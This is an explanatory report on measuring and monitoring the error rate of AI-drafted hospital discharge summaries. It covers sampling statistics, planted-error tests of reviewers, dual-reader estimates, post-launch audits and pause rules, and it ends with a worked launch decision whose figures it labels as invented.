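The comparison should also include staff time. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* argues that evaluations should count the effort of reviewing and editing AI text, and the effects on staff who use the record later. If a draft saves the ward doctor five minutes but the family doctor has to phone about a missing blood test, much of the time saved is lost.

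Published research is a poor substitute for local measurement. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation. Only two of those studies tested a system on data from elsewhere, and only one analysed the risks to patients.

### Why edits and approvals are weak evidence

A high approval rate can mean that the drafts are good or that reviewers read them carelessly, and so can a low edit count. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot on 100 hospital admissions. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, but the senior doctors who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. Edit counts alone would have made the AI drafts look better.

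Frequent editing does not mean that doctors catch the errors either. In the paediatric trial that Yesil describes, doctors edited most of the AI drafts but left in most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. Bedi and colleagues had three clinicians edit summaries containing known hallucinations. The clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of the hallucinated sentences when the system displayed its warnings and 47% when it did not. But they edited flagged and unflagged sentences at similar rates, so the warnings may not explain the difference.

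### Sampling finished summaries

The most direct method is to read a random sample of finished summaries against the full record. If a share p of all summaries contains a consequential error, the chance that a sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is close to 3/n. A sample of 500 without an error therefore supports a rate below 0.6%, or 6 in 1,000. The limit rises quickly if the readers find even one or two errors:

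| Summaries read | Upper limit with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Small tests can't rule out high error rates. Carenzo and colleagues' pilot had nine test cases, and even if all nine summaries had been perfect, the true error rate could plausibly have been 28%.

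Requiring a sample with no errors also rejects good systems. If the true error rate is 3 in 1,000, half the permitted rate, a sample of 500 will be free of errors only 22% of the time. A larger sample that allows for some errors is better. About 1,050 summaries with no more than two errors would support the same limit.

These limits assume that the readers find every error in the sample. If they find only 60% of errors, then finding none in a sample of 500 supports a limit of 1%, not 0.6%. Patients who speak through an interpreter need a separate sample, because a large general sample may include too few of them to give a useful estimate of the system's error rate for this group.

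### Planting known errors

Seeded errors are errors that a team plants in outputs to measure how many the reviewers find. For example, the team could change "stop ibuprofen" to "continue ibuprofen" in a correct summary. If the doctors find 30 of 50 such errors, their estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. If 1,000 summaries contained 15 real errors and a doctor read every summary, a catch rate in that range would leave between four and eight errors.

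This estimate is only valid if the planted errors resemble the real ones. Errors in medicines are easy to invent, so a team may plant too many of them:

| Kind of error | Planted | Caught | Real errors in 1,000 summaries | Doctors would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, doses and dates | 32 | 26 (81%) | 3 | 2.4 |
| Reasons, advice and wording | 18 | 4 (22%) | 12 | 2.7 |
| **Total** | **50** | **30 (60%)** | **15** | **5.1 (34%)** |

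The doctors caught 60% of the planted errors but would catch only about a third of the real ones. The 22% is itself uncertain because it is based on 18 planted errors, which gives an interval from 9% to 45%.

The team should also test several doctors. In Bedi and colleagues' study, three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents. Even counting omissions that the system had pointed out, one clinician identified at most 33% of the known omissions, while the other two identified at least 63%.

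A planted error must never reach a patient. The hospital could take these precautions:

- Plant errors only in copies of old records or in the records of invented patients.
- Keep the copies in a test system that cannot print, send a letter or write to a real record. If the test has to run in the doctors' normal queue, use invented patients only, and have the software block release whatever the doctor clicks.
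- Keep a register of every planted error, and have someone outside the test confirm afterwards that none is left in a working system.
- Tell the doctors that tests will take place, and reveal each planted error as soon as they finish the summary.
- Keep individual results out of staff appraisals, or doctors may put more effort into spotting tests than into helping patients.

Planted errors should also be fairly rare, since doctors may search harder when half the summaries contain one. Mixing 50 faulty summaries with 450 correct ones gives an error rate of 10%, which is still well above the hospital's 1.5%. Reading all 500 takes about 83 hours at ten minutes each.

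### Using two independent readers

Two people who read the same sample without seeing each other's notes can compare their lists to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reader found half of the first reader's errors. If that reader also found half of all the errors, there are 15 / 0.5 = 30 in total. Together the readers found 25, so they missed about five. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be from 25 to 36.

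The method assumes that a reader's chance of finding an error does not depend on whether the other reader found it. In practice, both readers will probably find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones. If the sample also contains 15 misleading sentences that neither reader would notice, the true total is 45, but the estimate is still 30.

Readers with different expertise can make the estimate too high. If a pharmacist finds 20 errors, mostly in medicines, and a doctor finds 15, mostly in advice, only two errors may appear on both lists. The formula then gives an estimate of 150 errors. The hospital should use readers with similar expertise for this test and calculate a separate total for each kind of error.

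### Comparing drafts with final versions

The software has to save each draft exactly as the model wrote it so that an auditor can see which errors reviewers miss. The auditor compares the draft with the record, marks the errors, and checks whether they are still in the version that was sent out. The paediatric trial used this method to measure what share of errors its doctors caught.

The comparison also reveals errors that the doctors introduced. Suppose auditors find 15 consequential errors in 1,000 of the hospital's drafts. Ten are still in the final versions, along with one that a doctor added while editing. The review caught a third of the draft errors, and the final versions contain 11 errors in total. Reading 1,000 drafts at the Salford clinicians' speed takes about 143 hours. Auditors can miss errors too, so a second reader should check part of the sample.

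### Two clinical evaluations

Asgari and colleagues used a framework called CREOLA to compare versions of their note-writing system. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the sentences their doctors checked came from 18 versions, with about 25 notes for each. The overall rates of 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions are therefore averages over all 18, including versions the team rejected.

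Comparing versions was more useful than the averages because it showed that the fact-extraction step raised major hallucinations from 4 to 25. A test of 25 notes can reveal a change that large, but it could not show whether a rise from 4 to 6 was more than chance.

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by researchers at Mount Sinai, a seven-hospital system in New York. They evaluated a summarising tool built into the hospitals' patient records, using 706 summaries it had written. They built an AI detector that splits each summary into small facts and checks them one by one. They developed the detector on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgements on five others, and ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

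The detector agreed with the physicians on 96.95% of the 295 facts in the five test summaries, so they disagreed on nine. If the detector was wrong about 3% of all facts, the true hallucination rate could be anywhere from about 9%, if every mistake was a false alarm, to about 15%, if every mistake was a missed hallucination, compared with the measured 12%. Five summaries are also too few to show how the detector handles unusual records.

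The Mount Sinai rate is eight times CREOLA's, but the two rates are not directly comparable. The studies covered different tasks, one counted small facts and the other whole sentences, and they may have defined hallucinations differently. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) shows how much a definition can matter. On notes from 100 consultations, an AI judge that accepted only literal restatements measured a hallucination rate of 35.2%, while trained clinicians measured 10.4%. When the judge's instructions allowed reasonable clinical inferences, its rate came within 1.3 percentage points of the clinicians'. The hospital should therefore write down what counts as a consequential error, with examples, before anyone starts counting.

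Two other findings from Mount Sinai may matter more to a hospital than the hallucination rate. On average, the tool used only 5.8% of the available notes. Notes often repeat each other, so it did not necessarily miss 94% of what mattered, but a detector that checks only the facts in a summary will miss omissions. The tool was also inconsistent. When it regenerated a summary, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. A hospital therefore has to save the original text, because it can't find out what a patient received by running the system again.

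### Monitoring after launch

An error rate measured before launch can become outdated when patients, staff or procedures change, but many hospitals may stop measuring once a system is in use. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the system after launch. Some may have had one and not described it.

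Hospitals cannot rely on staff to report problems unprompted. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes a European university hospital's AI assistant, which began with 28 physicians and grew to 1,028 users. Users gave less feedback in total after the pilot, although there were far more of them. Yuksel concludes that hospitals also need automated monitoring.

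For each summary, the hospital should log:

- the versions of the model, prompts and software
- the time of the draft and of the latest entry in the record
- the sources the doctor saw, the draft and the final version
- the risk score, any failed checks, and the doctor's name, changes and review time
- later corrections, complaints and harm to the patient

The times matter because a record can change after the model has read it. In the pilot that epocrates describes, many of the missing details were events that happened after the system wrote its draft overnight, or laboratory results stored outside the notes. Writing the draft later might fix the first problem and adding another data source might fix the second, but a better model would not fix either.

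The hospital also has to keep sampling. *Beyond Time Saved*, an article on AI note-taking, suggests that clinicians write their own short version of about one note in 20 before they look at the AI's. This can reveal details the AI regularly leaves out. The article also recommends spot checks of complicated conversations and a few standard questions for patients. The hospital could combine these with its daily audit of 40 summaries that the routing rule marked as safe, and repeat the planted-error test every three months.

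If routing works well, a week's audit of 280 summaries should contain about one consequential error. Suppose the hospital pauses the release of unread summaries whenever auditors find four or more. Chance alone would trigger a pause about once in 45 weeks. If the error rate tripled, the hospital would usually pause within a few weeks. Requiring five errors would produce fewer false alarms, but the hospital would take about twice as long to detect the increase.

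A pause need not stop everything. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose withholding, downgrading or suspending a system's actions when the conditions for safe use no longer hold. They distinguish between systems that need a person's permission for each action and those that may act alone within set limits. The hospital could move between these levels as follows:

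| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Four or more consequential errors in a week's audit | A doctor reads every summary |
| One error that could have killed a patient | Hold all summaries of that type the same day and look for similar cases |
| Several errors on one ward or in one patient group | Return that ward or group to the old process |
| Doctors catch fewer planted errors than the launch limit requires | Stop adding wards, and change the review |
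| A check, a log or a data source stops working | Hold all summaries until it works again |

Someone on duty must have the authority to order each response without calling a meeting. Staff also need to be able to write summaries by hand, or the hospital will be reluctant to stop the system even when it should.

### What to retest after a change

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends controlling every model update with criteria set in advance, documented approval and a way to return to the previous version. It also warns that a system can remain accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital or patient group. A supplier may change a model without involving the hospital, so *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* advises hospitals to keep their own record of the version in use.

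| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model | Everything, including the routing thresholds, because the new model may state its confidence differently |
| New prompt for one step | That step, the later steps and the finished summaries |
| New ward or patient group | Samples from that ward or group, and its routing threshold |
| New review screen, or less time for each review | Planted errors |
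| Update to the patient record system | Whether every note and prescription still reaches step 1 |

The hospital should test the finished summaries after every prompt change, because improving one step can harm another. It can keep a few hundred old records, with known answers, for these tests. It should run the system on each record several times, since it can write a good summary on one run and a faulty one on the next.

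### The hospital's launch decision

For four weeks, the hospital runs the new process alongside the old one without sending the new summaries to anyone. Doctors review the riskiest fifth of the summaries, and the rest go through unread. Auditors then read both versions for a random sample of 1,000 patients, without knowing which process produced which. The medical director signed the limits before the test began, because people who have seen the results can usually find a reason to move a limit. The results are invented:

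| Measure | Limit set in advance | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential errors in 1,000 summaries | Clearly fewer than with the old process | 11, compared with 28 | Yes |
| Planted errors caught: medicines, doses and dates | At least 75% | 26 of 32 (81%) | Yes |
| Planted errors caught: reasons, advice and wording | At least 50% | 4 of 18 (22%) | No |
| Errors in summaries that nobody reviewed | Upper limit of 0.6% | 2 in 500, so an upper limit of 1.3% | No |
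| Doctors' time for each risky summary | 20 minutes on average | 19 minutes | Yes |

The new process is safer than the old one, but it leaves 11 errors instead of the predicted six. Doctors catch too few errors in the reasons and advice. The unread summaries may well be safe enough, since two errors in 500 is close to the rate expected from good routing, but the sample is too small to be sure.

The hospital therefore launches the system on wards that discharge 100 patients a day and has doctors read every summary. This takes about 20 hours of their time a day, including 13 on summaries that the routing rule classifies as safe. The extra reading will probably catch few errors, but it gives patients some protection if the routing is worse than it looks. Meanwhile, the design team changes the screen so that each reason and piece of advice appears beside its source. It then tests the new screen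 with 50 newly planted errors of this kind. Doctors have to find at least 32, which would put the lower end of the interval at 50%.

Waiting could also harm patients, because if the test results are right, each day's 900 patients on the other wards receive about 15 more consequential errors under the old process than they would under the new one. The hospital should extend the fully reviewed version to those wards as soon as four weeks on the first wards confirm the results. Reading every summary would then take 200 hours a day, some of which doctors could cover with the time they save by no longer writing summaries by hand.

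Releasing summaries unread has to wait longer. To show that low-risk drafts meet the 0.6% limit, auditors would have to read about 3,500 of them before doctors correct them, and find no more than 13 errors. At 40 a day, that would take about three months.
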